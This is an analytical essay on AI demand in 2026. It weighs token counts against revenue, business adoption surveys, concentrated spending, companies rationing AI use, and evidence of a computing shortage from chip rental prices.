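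From these five reasons Matsuoka concludes that underlying demand is plausibly growing two- to threefold a year, where the counts show four- to sevenfold. The survey contains no calculation that leads from one range to the other, but it is possible to work out what the conclusion requires. Let T be the number of tokens counted in a year and s the share of them that reflects demand Matsuoka would accept as real. Then

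growth in real demand = (s₁ ÷ s₀) × (T₁ ÷ T₀)

where 0 marks the earlier year and 1 the later. A bias that stays the same size drops out. If unrequested summaries were a third of all tokens in both years, the total would be too high in each, but its growth rate would be right. Only a bias that is getting worse can inflate growth.

If token use grew fourfold in a year but real demand only doubled, the share of tokens reflecting real demand must have halved. If token use grew sevenfold and real demand threefold, that share must have fallen by 57 per cent. A share of 80 per cent in mid-2025 would therefore have dropped to between 34 and 40 per cent by mid-2026. If the five biases contributed equally, each would have cut the growth factor by 13 to 16 per cent.

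Several steps here rely on judgement. There is good reason to believe that each bias exists and pushes in the stated direction, and rereading almost certainly grew as agents spread. But Matsuoka doesn't quantify any single bias, and they don't all apply to the same data. Migration inflates OpenRouter's count but not China's total. Unrequested summaries affect Google's figures but hardly affect OpenRouter's, because its customers are developers. Selective disclosure affects which companies' figures become public, so discounting the published figures can't correct for it. The starting range is also a choice, since four to seven describes Google and OpenRouter but leaves out Microsoft's slower growth and China's faster growth.

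The discount also mixes separate questions. People still use tokens that are sold below cost. Whether that use would continue at normal prices is important, but that is a question about who pays. Unrequested summaries use real chips, so they count as computing used, though not as evidence of what people want. Only some of the five objections apply to the premise that use is growing, so the right discount is smaller than Matsuoka's.

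Matsuoka recommends tracking dollars alongside tokens, which avoids several of the biases. Users don't pay Google for summaries they didn't request, and traffic that moves between sellers doesn't add to their combined revenue. Measured by revenue, growth looks faster than Matsuoka's range of two- to threefold, since OpenAI and Anthropic together earned a little over five times as much as a year earlier. But OpenAI's revenue grew between two and a half and three times, which is within that range, while Anthropic's grew twelvefold. The two companies' combined revenue can also grow faster than the market if they are winning customers from competitors.

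### Did growth break in mid-2026?

Matsuoka also claims that in 2025 developers built agents that took in as much text as possible, on the theory that more context gave better results. During the first half of 2026, by this account, many customers instead trimmed what agents read, set budgets and sent easy jobs to cheaper models. That June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentioned companies having second thoughts about their AI spending.

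Matsuoka dates the turn to the second quarter and concludes that growth rates measured before then no longer describe the market. That would also undercut the adjusted estimate of two- to threefold growth and a Goldman Sachs forecast from May that token use would rise 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, or about 2.2 times a year. Matsuoka treats all of these as upper limits until two quarters of later data are available. The evidence for a turn was thin at the time. The survey gives no figures for the collapse it describes in businesses' tokens per request, and it reports that OpenRouter's volume was still accelerating in late June.

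Whether such a turn would mean less use depends on a simple identity:

tokens = tasks × tokens per task

If a company gives its agents 80 per cent more tasks and cuts the tokens for each by 40 per cent, its token count rises by only 8 per cent (1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08). A chart of its tokens would look almost flat, although the company uses AI for almost twice as much work. A simple software limit could produce such a saving. If the 20-step agent could read only 10,000 tokens at each step, its job would take 220,000 tokens instead of 410,000. Matsuoka accepts this and classes token-saving as a gain in efficiency. Growth in use, unlike growth in tokens, would stop only if the number of tasks stopped growing.

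Total tokens can also grow because each task uses more of them, and before mid-2026 this clearly drove part of the growth. Agents on OpenRouter used about 15 times as many tokens per request as people did. At that ratio, if agents' share of requests rises from 2 to 10 per cent in a year, total tokens rise by 88 per cent with no increase in requests. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* attributed Anthropic's growth to a combination of more customers, more agents, more steps and more tokens per task.

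#### Tokens after June

Growth doesn't seem to have slowed in the early data from the second half of the year. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' software to many models. Vercel reported that the gateway's token volume grew 20 per cent in May (*DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend*, 2026), 29 per cent in June (*Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens*, 2026) and 59 per cent in July (*DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*, 2026).

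Requests didn't generally use fewer tokens either. Kimi K3, a model for long agent jobs that the Chinese developer Moonshot released that month, used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor. Vercel found that most of this traffic was new rather than moved from Moonshot's older models, whose use fell only slightly.

OpenRouter's token volume nearly tripled between March and July, according to Asplund in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. The article's revenue figures seem inconsistent, however. It estimates that revenue grew 29 per cent a month for four months, which would nearly triple it. But it also reports that revenue per token fell by about 60 per cent over roughly the same period, in which case tripling the tokens would raise revenue by only about a fifth. The fall in revenue per token may cover a different period or a different kind of revenue.

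Traffic on Vercel and OpenRouter is imperfect evidence of overall growth, because both services might gain from the economising that Matsuoka describes. They sell a convenient way to switch between models, which a company needs if it wants to send easy work to a cheaper one. Their traffic could boom while the same customers cut back elsewhere. The leading developers would lose from such a shift, so their sales are a stricter test of whether use is growing.

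#### Revenue after June

Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose 47 per cent, after rising 144 per cent in the second quarter. The increase was also smaller in dollars, at $5.4 billion compared with about $6.8 billion in the second quarter. Most of the company's revenue depends on how much customers use its products, so this is roughly what we would expect to see if customers were economising.

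Lower prices explain little of it. In its filing, Anthropic attributes a reduction of about $600 million to price cuts on new models and to contractual discounts. Adding that amount back would raise the quarter's growth only from 47 to 52 per cent.

Competition explains more of Anthropic's slowdown. OpenAI's revenue grew nearly 50 per cent in the same quarter, after what The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* described as slower growth. OpenAI's business sales doubled to about half the total, which implies that they rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion while consumer sales rose from about $4.2 billion to $5 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on models that customers liked less and a strong new model from OpenAI. He also mentions claims that use dips in the summer, and expects growth to pick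 up again in the fourth quarter.

Combining the two companies removes the effect of customers moving between them. Together their revenue rose from about $18.3 billion to $27.0 billion, or 48 per cent in three months. OpenAI's revenue for the first quarter isn't public, but as long as it was no higher than in the second, combined growth in the second quarter was at least 60 per cent. So growth in spending on the two leaders slowed after the second quarter, but it was still fast. At 48 per cent a quarter, revenue would multiply by 4.7 in a year. That is close to the rate of the previous twelve months and well above the 19 to 32 per cent a quarter needed to double or triple revenue in a year.

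If customers used fewer tokens for each task, as Matsuoka argues, and paid no more for each token, then spending could grow by half only if the number of tasks grew by more than half. Larger savings per task would imply even faster growth in the number of tasks. This inference would fail if customers had moved to more expensive models, and some did. On Vercel's gateway, the average price of an Anthropic token rose in July from 3.4 to 4.4 times the average for other providers' tokens, partly because Claude Fable 5, an expensive model, returned after a three-week suspension under US export controls.

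Much of the growth came from existing customers. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which by the usual definition means that customers from a year ago now spend nine times as much. Such growth can't go on indefinitely, because each customer has only so much work to hand over. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus not to expect comparable rates, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

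Forecasters have so far been too cautious. In July the research firm Gartner (2026) predicted that spending on generative models would rise 117 per cent in 2026, and that spending on AI models and platforms together would reach $64 billion. It noted that businesses were scrutinising their AI budgets more closely. By the end of September Anthropic had taken in $33.2 billion for the year, and OpenAI had taken in $16.7 billion in the second and third quarters. If their fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third quarter's, the two companies would exceed Gartner's total for the whole market, though that total may exclude some of their revenue, such as consumer subscriptions.

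Matsuoka asked for two quarters of evidence, but only one is complete. OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion at the end of September, compared with a pace of $40 billion over the whole quarter, which suggests that its sales were still rising. No comparable token count covers the months after July, so a fall in tokens per task since then would show up only indirectly.

### How falling prices raise use

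Spending is the number of tokens multiplied by their average price. When the price falls by 13.6 per cent, as it did on Vercel's gateway in July, customers must buy about 16 per cent more tokens for spending to stay level. If they buy more than that, spending rises, and economists call the demand elastic. Cheaper tokens can have this effect because people use AI more for work they already give it, and because more jobs become worth automating. Developers can also design products that check an answer several times when each check costs almost nothing.

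The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen sharply. Matsuoka cites a Stanford estimate that matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, became about 280 times cheaper in two years. But customers usually move to better models and longer jobs, so the average price they pay per token falls much more slowly, and sometimes rises. In September, Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, showing that the price American businesses pay per token was now falling fast too.

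Vercel's figures make it possible to follow volume, spending and price together:

| Month in 2026 | Tokens | Spending | Average price per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | +20% | +43% | up almost 20% |
| June | +29% | +27% | about flat |
| July | +59% | +37% | −13.6% |
| April to July, combined | about 2.5 times | about 2.5 times | about flat |

Volume more than doubled over the three months, while the average price ended roughly where it began, so something other than price was driving most of the growth. In June, volume rose 29 per cent with no fall in price. July looks like a case of elastic demand, since the price fell, use rose sharply and total spending increased. But if volume would have risen another 29 per cent in July anyway, cheaper tokens can account for at most about 23 per cent of extra volume on top of that.

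Even that probably overstates the effect, because the models hardly got cheaper in July. Vercel calculated that the average price would have been flat if customers had kept using the same mix of models as in June, so the whole decline came from a change in the mix. Suppose a team buys 10 million tokens from a model that costs $10 per million, then adds 10 million from one that costs $1 per million. Its bill rises from $100 to $110, and its average price per million drops from $10 to $5.50, although neither model's price has changed. In this example, the extra use caused the drop in the average price.

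Similarly, about 85 per cent of the tokens that OpenAI's customers on the gateway added in July went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family, and the average cost of an OpenAI token fell to 58 per cent of its June level. Other customers did replace one model with another. In software for personal assistants, Google's share of tokens fell by more than half in a month, while the share of DeepSeek, a much cheaper Chinese rival, more than tripled.

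Price changes also varied widely between customers. The median team's price per token fell by only 2.9 per cent. A quarter of teams cut theirs by more than 30 per cent, typically after paying well above the average. Another quarter, which had typically paid below the average, saw their price rise by at least 20 per cent. Vercel values every request at the developer's published price, so none of these figures reflect private discounts.

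Cheap models increase use even when no seller cuts prices, because they let companies run large volumes of simple work that they would never have sent to a premium model. By July DeepSeek handled a quarter of Vercel's tokens, up from less than 1 per cent in April, while its share of spending barely moved. Anthropic processed 30 per cent of the tokens and received 65 per cent of the spending. Token use on cheap models can therefore grow very fast while adding little to the industry's revenue.

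At the premium end of the market, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5, its newest model when it filed to go public in October, cut customers' costs per task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A customer who switches must run about 67 per cent more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much as before. If customers add only half that much, they will use Claude a third more but pay Anthropic a fifth less.

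## How widely and deeply businesses use generative AI

Firms that were already Anthropic customers a year ago now spend about nine times as much. Either companies in general have come to depend on Claude, or a few have become enormous buyers. Widespread dependence would be much stronger evidence that businesses have seriously adopted generative AI.

A firm can count as an adopter at very different stages. Suppose an insurer buys 500 chatbot subscriptions for its staff in January. By March, some of them use the chatbot to draft letters. In June, the insurer starts using a model to sort every incoming claim, and the claims department would fall behind without it. In September, the supplier doubles its price, and the insurer pays. Surveys can easily detect the subscriptions and the letters. The insurer's response to the price rise is a far better guide to what it would do in a downturn, but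 hardly any surveys measure such responses.

### One economy, several adoption rates

At the end of 2025, 18 per cent of American firms used AI according to one survey, while another found that firms using AI employed 78 per cent of the workforce. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared the two for the Federal Reserve. The range is even wider with the Census Bureau's older question and a different weighting of its results:

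| Measure, late 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services (September) | about 10% |
| Firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same survey, counting each firm by its number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Workers whose firm uses large language models, according to executives | 54% |
| Workers whose firm uses any AI, according to executives | 78% |

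The top two rows differ because the Census Bureau changed the wording of its question. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services", so a bakery that wrote its advertisements with a chatbot could truthfully answer no. The new question covers "any of its business functions", and the share of businesses answering yes nearly doubled.

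Estimates of AI use also differ depending on whether they count each firm once or weight firms by their number of employees. Allen reports that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 per cent of American firms but provide 27 per cent of jobs, while firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1 per cent of firms and provide 56 per cent of jobs. Suppose AI use is 17 per cent among small firms, 28 per cent among medium-sized ones and 37 per cent among the largest, which is close to what the Census Bureau found. The national rate is then 18 per cent if each firm counts once, and 30 per cent if firms are weighted by employees.

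Allen judges that differences in samples and in what each survey counts probably explain most of the variation. Weighting by employees can't explain most of it, because Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, applied employee weights to the Census Bureau's data and got only 32 per cent, well under half the executives' figure. The remaining gap must come from who answered and how they understood the question. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to report using AI, and that people answering the Census survey may think only of substantial use.

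### The newest readings

The Census Bureau's survey is the best guide to how many American firms use AI. The Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses and questions roughly 200,000 of them every two weeks. According to Bonney and colleagues, only about one in ten replied last winter, but that produced some 117,000 responses. The question covers all AI, including older kinds such as voice recognition.

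Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the full series under the broader wording. Use rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 19.8 per cent in mid-April 2026 and 24.6 per cent in early October. The pace of growth roughly doubled after April, while some of the heaviest users were cutting back.

An executive order has since led the bureau to change the question again. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The first reading under the new wording was 24.2 per cent, and the next, for the two weeks to 1 November, was 25.0 per cent. Any effect of the new name seems small so far.

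Large firms are the most likely to use AI. In Willison's averages of six successive surveys, 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used it by early October, up from around 30 per cent in February. Among firms with one to four employees, 23.3 per cent did. Use varies just as widely between industries. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a rate in May of 39.7 per cent in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and around 14 per cent in retail.

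Firms' expectations of their own AI use have also become more accurate. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares expected use with actual use six months later. In 2023, firms expected use to grow much faster than it did. In late 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

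Ramp, a spending-management company, measures AI adoption from payments rather than survey answers, counting a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product or service during the month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist, puts the rate at 56.8 per cent in October 2026 (Kharazian, 2026). The rate was 45 per cent in November 2025, when Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported no growth, and 50.6 per cent in April 2026 (VentureBeat, 2026). Ramp then changed its method, which may account for part of the later increase. Under the new method, the rate was already about 56 per cent in July.

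The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) concludes from this index that more than half of all businesses pay for AI. That goes too far, because the index covers only Ramp's customers. If more than half of businesses nationally did pay for AI, most of them would have told the Census Bureau that they hadn't used any in the past two weeks. The index also misses use that costs a firm nothing extra, such as free chatbots and AI features inside other software.

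Surveys of executives give the highest rates. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) summarises a survey that McKinsey conducted in May and June, with 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. More than a third of respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. That share has almost no room to rise, and it was already 88 per cent in 2025 among the organisations covered by Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Of those organisations, 70 per cent used generative AI.

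Businesses outside the United States are also adopting AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69 per cent of firms actively used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

### Wide use and concentrated spending

Most firms that use AI use it in only a few business functions. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 per cent of adopters used it in three or fewer, most often sales and marketing. Where workers used generative AI, the most common task was writing or editing. Allen reports another survey, from November 2025, in which 41 per cent of workers used generative AI in their jobs but only 12 per cent had used it every day or nearly every day of the previous week.

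Few companies let agents work alone. In Bain's survey of 951 large companies, only 7 per cent ran fully autonomous agents in production. A person had to approve the agent's actions at 38 per cent of the companies, and another 32 per cent let agents act within limits and brought in a person for exceptions. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8 per cent in late 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. That is about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary company card payments, so staff probably still start most of the work.

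An engineer who starts and supervises an agent every morning may depend on it more than a firm depends on an automated process it neglects. Spending is a better measure of how deeply firms use AI than whether the use is automated, and it varies widely. In October, the top 1 per cent of firms in Ramp's data spent a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee, less than the $20 price of a basic monthly Claude subscription.

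Kharazian estimates that 1 per cent of businesses supply 80 per cent of the business revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. These are largely technology, finance and technical-services companies with venture-capital backing. Engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. The adoption surveys therefore cover a very different group from the businesses that supply most of the revenue. The Census Bureau's headline rate counts a retailer whose staff write emails with a chatbot the same as a software company that runs agents all day.

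There are signs of deeper use outside engineering. Customer-service departments' share of spending rose from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October, possibly because companies were installing support chatbots. Spending at the median firm rose by $0.93 per employee in October, or about 6 per cent. Kharazian calls growth at typical firms sluggish, but October's pace would double their spending in a year. Even then, it would be only about $33 per employee.

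### Large customers and renewals

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus counted 11,900 customers that each brought in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. According to Sacra, these customers supplied $26.1 billion over the year to September 2026, or 74 per cent of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. Some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, an average of about $230 each.

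A twelvefold increase in customers of this size is hard to explain by experiments alone, since 11,900 companies would have to be running expensive trials at once. But the threshold counts spending over the previous twelve months, so a firm that spent heavily in the spring and stopped in August would still be on the list. Revenue also depends less on the largest customers. Those outside the top five supplied 79 per cent of it in the third quarter, which together with the nine-month figure suggests that the top five's share fell from about 29 per cent in the first half to 21 per cent.

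There is little direct evidence on how many customers cancel. Net revenue retention of 900 per cent normally includes customers who left, but rapid growth among the rest can hide their departure. If half of a group of equal-sized customers cancelled and the other half spent 18 times as much as before, retention would still be 900 per cent. Contracts also provide little evidence that customers will stay. At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future revenue, up from $10.8 billion in June but less than Anthropic had earned in the previous three months.

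Businesses also appear to be growing more committed to AI. Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* found that the average contract with an AI company rose from about $39,000 in 2023 to $530,000 in 2025. Those contracts include products built on the leading models, such as customer-service agents, which may be harder to drop than a chatbot subscription.

A firm that cancels a subscription may also just be changing suppliers, which lowers one supplier's revenue without reducing the use of AI. The Information described how Google had added its Gemini chatbot to its office software, which gave businesses a reason to stop paying for ChatGPT or Claude. According to Sacra, Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market.

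### What adopters get for their money

Bain's survey is the most cited evidence that the returns are disappointing. Bain surveyed executives at companies with revenue above $100 million in nine sectors and finished in April, according to The Star's *AI savings misses should make executives uncomfortable* (2026). Thirty-seven per cent of the companies had aimed to cut costs by 11 to 20 per cent, the most common target. Among companies that measured the outcome, nearly 40 per cent saved 10 per cent or less.

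The shortfall is smaller than that comparison suggests, because a quarter of the companies had aimed to save no more than 10 per cent. The Decoder's *Bain study finds companies miss AI savings targets* reports that 43 per cent saved more than 10 per cent, and 14 per cent saved more than 21 per cent. Bain also describes the same disappointment with each earlier wave of automation, including simple software robots that predate generative AI. The survey therefore partly measures how well large companies forecast savings from any new software.

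When AI saves companies less than they expected, they may still keep using it at today's prices, but there is less room for prices to rise. Suppose a firm spends $200 million a year on a process and pays $10 million a year for AI that it expects to cut that spending by 15 per cent, or $30 million. If the AI saves only 8 per cent, or $16 million, the firm gains $6 million a year instead of the $20 million it expected, but cancelling would still leave it worse off. If the price of the AI doubled, keeping it would lose the firm $4 million a year.

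This may partly explain why 90 per cent of Bain's companies planned to increase their budgets anyway. But 44 per cent intended to fund the next round of AI with savings from earlier automation, and those savings had often fallen short. Bain, which advises companies on such projects, calls this "a circular bet with a structural leak". If the expected savings don't arrive, those budgets could shrink even without a fall in the stock market.

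Evidence on profits and productivity is weaker still. In the McKinsey survey, 37 per cent of respondents credited AI with some increase in operating profit, though nearly nine in ten said their organisations used it. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives had seen no effect from AI on productivity or employment at their own firms over the previous three years, but that executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three. The finding of no effect may understate what heavy users gain now, because capable agents did not exist for much of the earlier period. It still shows that most firms adopted AI before their executives could see any benefit from it.

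Some narrow uses have clear benefits. Bain describes a system at Amazon that tracks changes in value-added tax rules around the world. It cut the time staff needed for each update from 26 minutes to 2, and experts accepted 80 per cent of the AI's summaries without changes. Using AI for a narrow task like this, where the necessary data is already available, is easier to justify than encouraging people to use more AI in general.

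### Rationing and the price of use

In early 2026, companies commonly encouraged their employees to use AI, and the bills surprised some of them, such as Uber, which capped employees' use. Amazon closed its ranking of token use, and an executive there told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* repeats a consultant's story that one client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. The story is third-hand, and the sum seems doubtful because it would be about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter.

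The Amazon and Uber cases provide different evidence about demand. Amazon's staff were running tasks that nobody wanted done, so ending the contest reduced token use without reducing useful work. Uber's staff presumably wanted most of what they asked for, but they didn't pay for the tokens themselves. An employee who doesn't pay will use an agent for any job worth the effort of typing the request, even if it costs the company $50 and is worth $5. Under a cap, someone has to compare those two amounts. An Uber executive said the spending was getting "harder to justify" because the company saw no clear link between token use and better features for its customers.

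A cap can halve a company's use and still leave it spending far more than it planned. Suppose a firm budgets $12 million for the year but spends it all by the end of April, at $3 million a month. If its managers approve another $12 million for the remaining eight months, the firm will spend twice its original budget over the year, even though the drop to $1.5 million a month looks like collapsing demand.

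If firms capped AI spending because the work wasn't worth paying for, spending should keep falling after the cap, and firms should start to cancel. If they had merely been careless until they faced real prices, spending should dip while they cut waste and choose cheaper models, then recover. Axios covers the original decisions at Uber and Amazon but not what either company did in the second half of the year. Ramp's data show what happened at other heavy users.

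In August the median spending of the top 1 per cent of firms fell 9.7 per cent, from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). Some had made cheaper models the default for all staff, and summer holidays may also have contributed. Companies had already been reluctant to buy the most expensive model, Claude Fable 5. A month after its launch, it accounted for only 6 per cent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI*. Kharazian took this as a sign of a limit to what businesses would pay.

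By October the top 1 per cent were spending $10,200 per employee, about 40 per cent more than in August. The size of this rebound is uncertain because Ramp revises its figures as late transactions arrive and spending by such a small group is volatile. But its direction fits much better with firms adjusting to a real price than with firms giving up on AI. The most capable models' share of spending also recovered slightly, from 67.7 to 69.5 per cent.

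Total AI spending by Ramp's customers grew by only 1.65 per cent in October, to a new high. The average price of a token fell 21 per cent over the month, while spending on tokens rose 2.1 per cent at OpenAI and 0.5 per cent at Anthropic, which implies that businesses bought over a quarter more tokens for almost the same money. Anthropic's overall sales seem to have grown faster than spending by Ramp's customers. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. Ramp's customers are American, and its data may miss some of what companies buy through cloud marketplaces.

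The top 1 per cent, by contrast, were spending about 28 per cent more per employee in October than they had in July, before they cut back. Since tokens had also become cheaper, they were probably using more AI than in July. That supports the premise that use is growing among the heaviest users, though many of them depend on venture capital. Neither the caps nor the price cuts have yet tested how much the typical firm, which spends about $16 a month per employee, would pay to keep the software.

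## Whether computing capacity is short

Computing capacity, as well as money, limited customers' use of AI in 2026. In the spring, Anthropic reduced what its subscribers received for the same fee, and cloud companies told investors that demand exceeded the capacity they could install. Rents for AI chips kept rising into the autumn but fell in November, when SpaceX, which rents out chips on a huge scale, cut some of its prices by up to 35 per cent. The optimists' case depends on the shortage having been real and on demand outlasting a fall in funding. The evidence for the shortage is much stronger than the evidence that demand would last.

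### Prices and queues

A shortage means that buyers want more than is available at the current price. Its symptoms depend on whether that price can change. Chip rents can change with every contract, so when there are too few chips, rents rise until some buyers give up. A $20 subscription stays at $20, so the seller has to ration with usage limits, slower answers or weaker models.

High chip rents and subscription limits can both occur without a shortage. A high rent means that chips are scarce relative to what buyers will pay, but if everyone who pays it gets a chip, there is strictly no shortage. Subscriptions would have limits even if machines were plentiful. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Lennart Heim, who studies AI computing, explains that using AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much, whereas a heavy user of office software costs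 little more than a light one. An AI company that charges heavy and light users the same fee therefore has to cap heavy use. A sudden tightening of limits is better evidence of a shortage than the existence of limits.

### Rationing in the spring

Anthropic tightened its limits on Claude sharply in late March. Some heavy users hit their five-hour limits in 20 minutes, and the company told subscribers that their sessions would use up the allowance faster at peak hours. It also stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Martin Alderson, who follows AI services on a personal blog, reports that in the same period Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in one model and temporarily removed three older models from Claude Code. Over 30 days the Claude website was fully available 98.92 per cent of the time, so it was down or impaired for nearly eight hours.

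Anthropic's next step suggests that it had been short of machines. It rented Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300 megawatts that Elon Musk's companies had built for their own models, and said it would use the capacity for subscribers. *Where Are All the Data Centers*, from Where's Your Ed At, the newsletter of prominent AI industry critic Ed Zitron, reports that Anthropic doubled the five-hour limit and dropped the peak-hour restriction. Zitron suspects that Anthropic was reacting to the popularity of Codex, OpenAI's rival coding tool. Competition may explain the timing, but Anthropic still needed the machines to offer subscribers more use.

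OpenAI's closure of Sora, its video generator, is weaker evidence of a shortage. The company began shutting it down as Codex reached four million developers a week. Video uses so many tokens that cutting it is an obvious way to save computing. But a company might close a costly product that earned little even if chips were plentiful.

Chinese suppliers also struggled to meet demand. Alibaba's chief executive said in November 2025 that the company could not install servers as fast as demand was growing. Four months later, Alderson found that Alibaba's cloud produced a median of 6 tokens a second from its own leading model. Epoch AI treats about 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed users find acceptable.

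### What the cloud companies reported

Executives at the largest cloud companies described a shortage of capacity. In February 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said capacity was the top question keeping the company's leaders awake, in remarks quoted in Tunguz's *What If We Run Out of Capacity*. He also said Google would have earned more if it had more computing to sell. Microsoft reported that it had added a gigawatt of capacity in the first quarter and would double its total in two years. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, were also renting more capacity. BNEF's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* reports that in the six months to March they signed leases worth perhaps more than $100 billion with neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in AI chips.

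According to Nvidia, little had changed by November. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's earnings call, reports that cloud providers' machines were fully occupied and that customers were renewing multi-year leases on Nvidia's older Hopper chips at twice the original price. Nvidia benefits if people believe capacity is short, but renewals at double the price are hard to explain without scarcity.

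Unfilled cloud orders are limited evidence that computing capacity is short now. Much of the backlog covers services due in later years, so it would be large even if every customer had all the machines it needed today. It also mostly reflects what two developers expect to need. According to a May count by Where's Your Ed At, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed $748 billion to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, more than half of the three companies' backlog of signed but undelivered cloud business.

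### The rent of a chip

Chip rents are a more up-to-date measure than backlogs, and they were falling by late November. The company Ornn tracks the prices of actual rental deals and publishes an index for each main type of Nvidia chip. The table uses the November readings from SpaceX资讯 (2026), *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. The peaks are calculated from the reported falls.

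| Chip | Peak rent per hour | Rent on 23 November | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 (Hopper) | about $7.77, 11 November | $6.53 | 16% |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about $9.95, 8 November | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| B300 (newer Blackwell) | about $14.30, mid-October | $10.87 | 24% |

In the same weeks, SpaceX lowered the rent for small groups of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, the research firm SemiAnalysis told clients. That is about what Anthropic and Google pay for large groups. Small customers had been paying extra to get any chips at all, and most of that premium has gone. Weeks earlier, SemiAnalysis had found that rents were still rising.

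Musk disputed that GPU rental prices were falling across the board. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), he said that prices were falling for groups of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer but rising for some large, tightly connected clusters, and that SpaceX's average rental price was going up. Musk has a financial interest in saying this because SpaceX rents out chips, but the split is plausible. Many small customers can use whatever chips are available, whereas training a large model requires thousands of chips wired together in one place.

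Prices in the index then moved in different directions. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 on 28 November, up 4.7 per cent in a week. The H100 and H200 also rose, while the B300 fell to $10.85. Price levels are less certain than their direction because different measures cover different deals. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so the large gap between $2.74 and Ornn's H200 figures is probably due largely to the kinds of contract each index covers.

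Even after the fall, a Blackwell chip seems to rent for far more than its full cost. Zitron puts the price of a B200 at about $50,000, and an analyst he cites puts data-centre construction at about $14 million a megawatt, or about $17,000 for a chip that draws 1.2 kilowatts. Spread over five years at 10 per cent interest, that $67,000 comes to about $2 an hour, before electricity and staff. At $9.07 an hour, a chip rented around the clock would bring in $79,000 a year, more than the initial $67,000. These costs are rough, and few chips are rented every hour, but the gap is large enough that even large errors would not close it. Rents this high are a sign of scarcity, and even if they fell by half, that would not show that the world has too many chips. They may not last, because they also give every owner a reason to build more.

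### How many tokens the world's chips could produce

Rents depend on how sellers and buyers behave. In May, Epoch AI looked at the hardware instead, calculating how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce if every rack sold by the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. There were about 48,000 of these racks, each with 72 chips, and together they had roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

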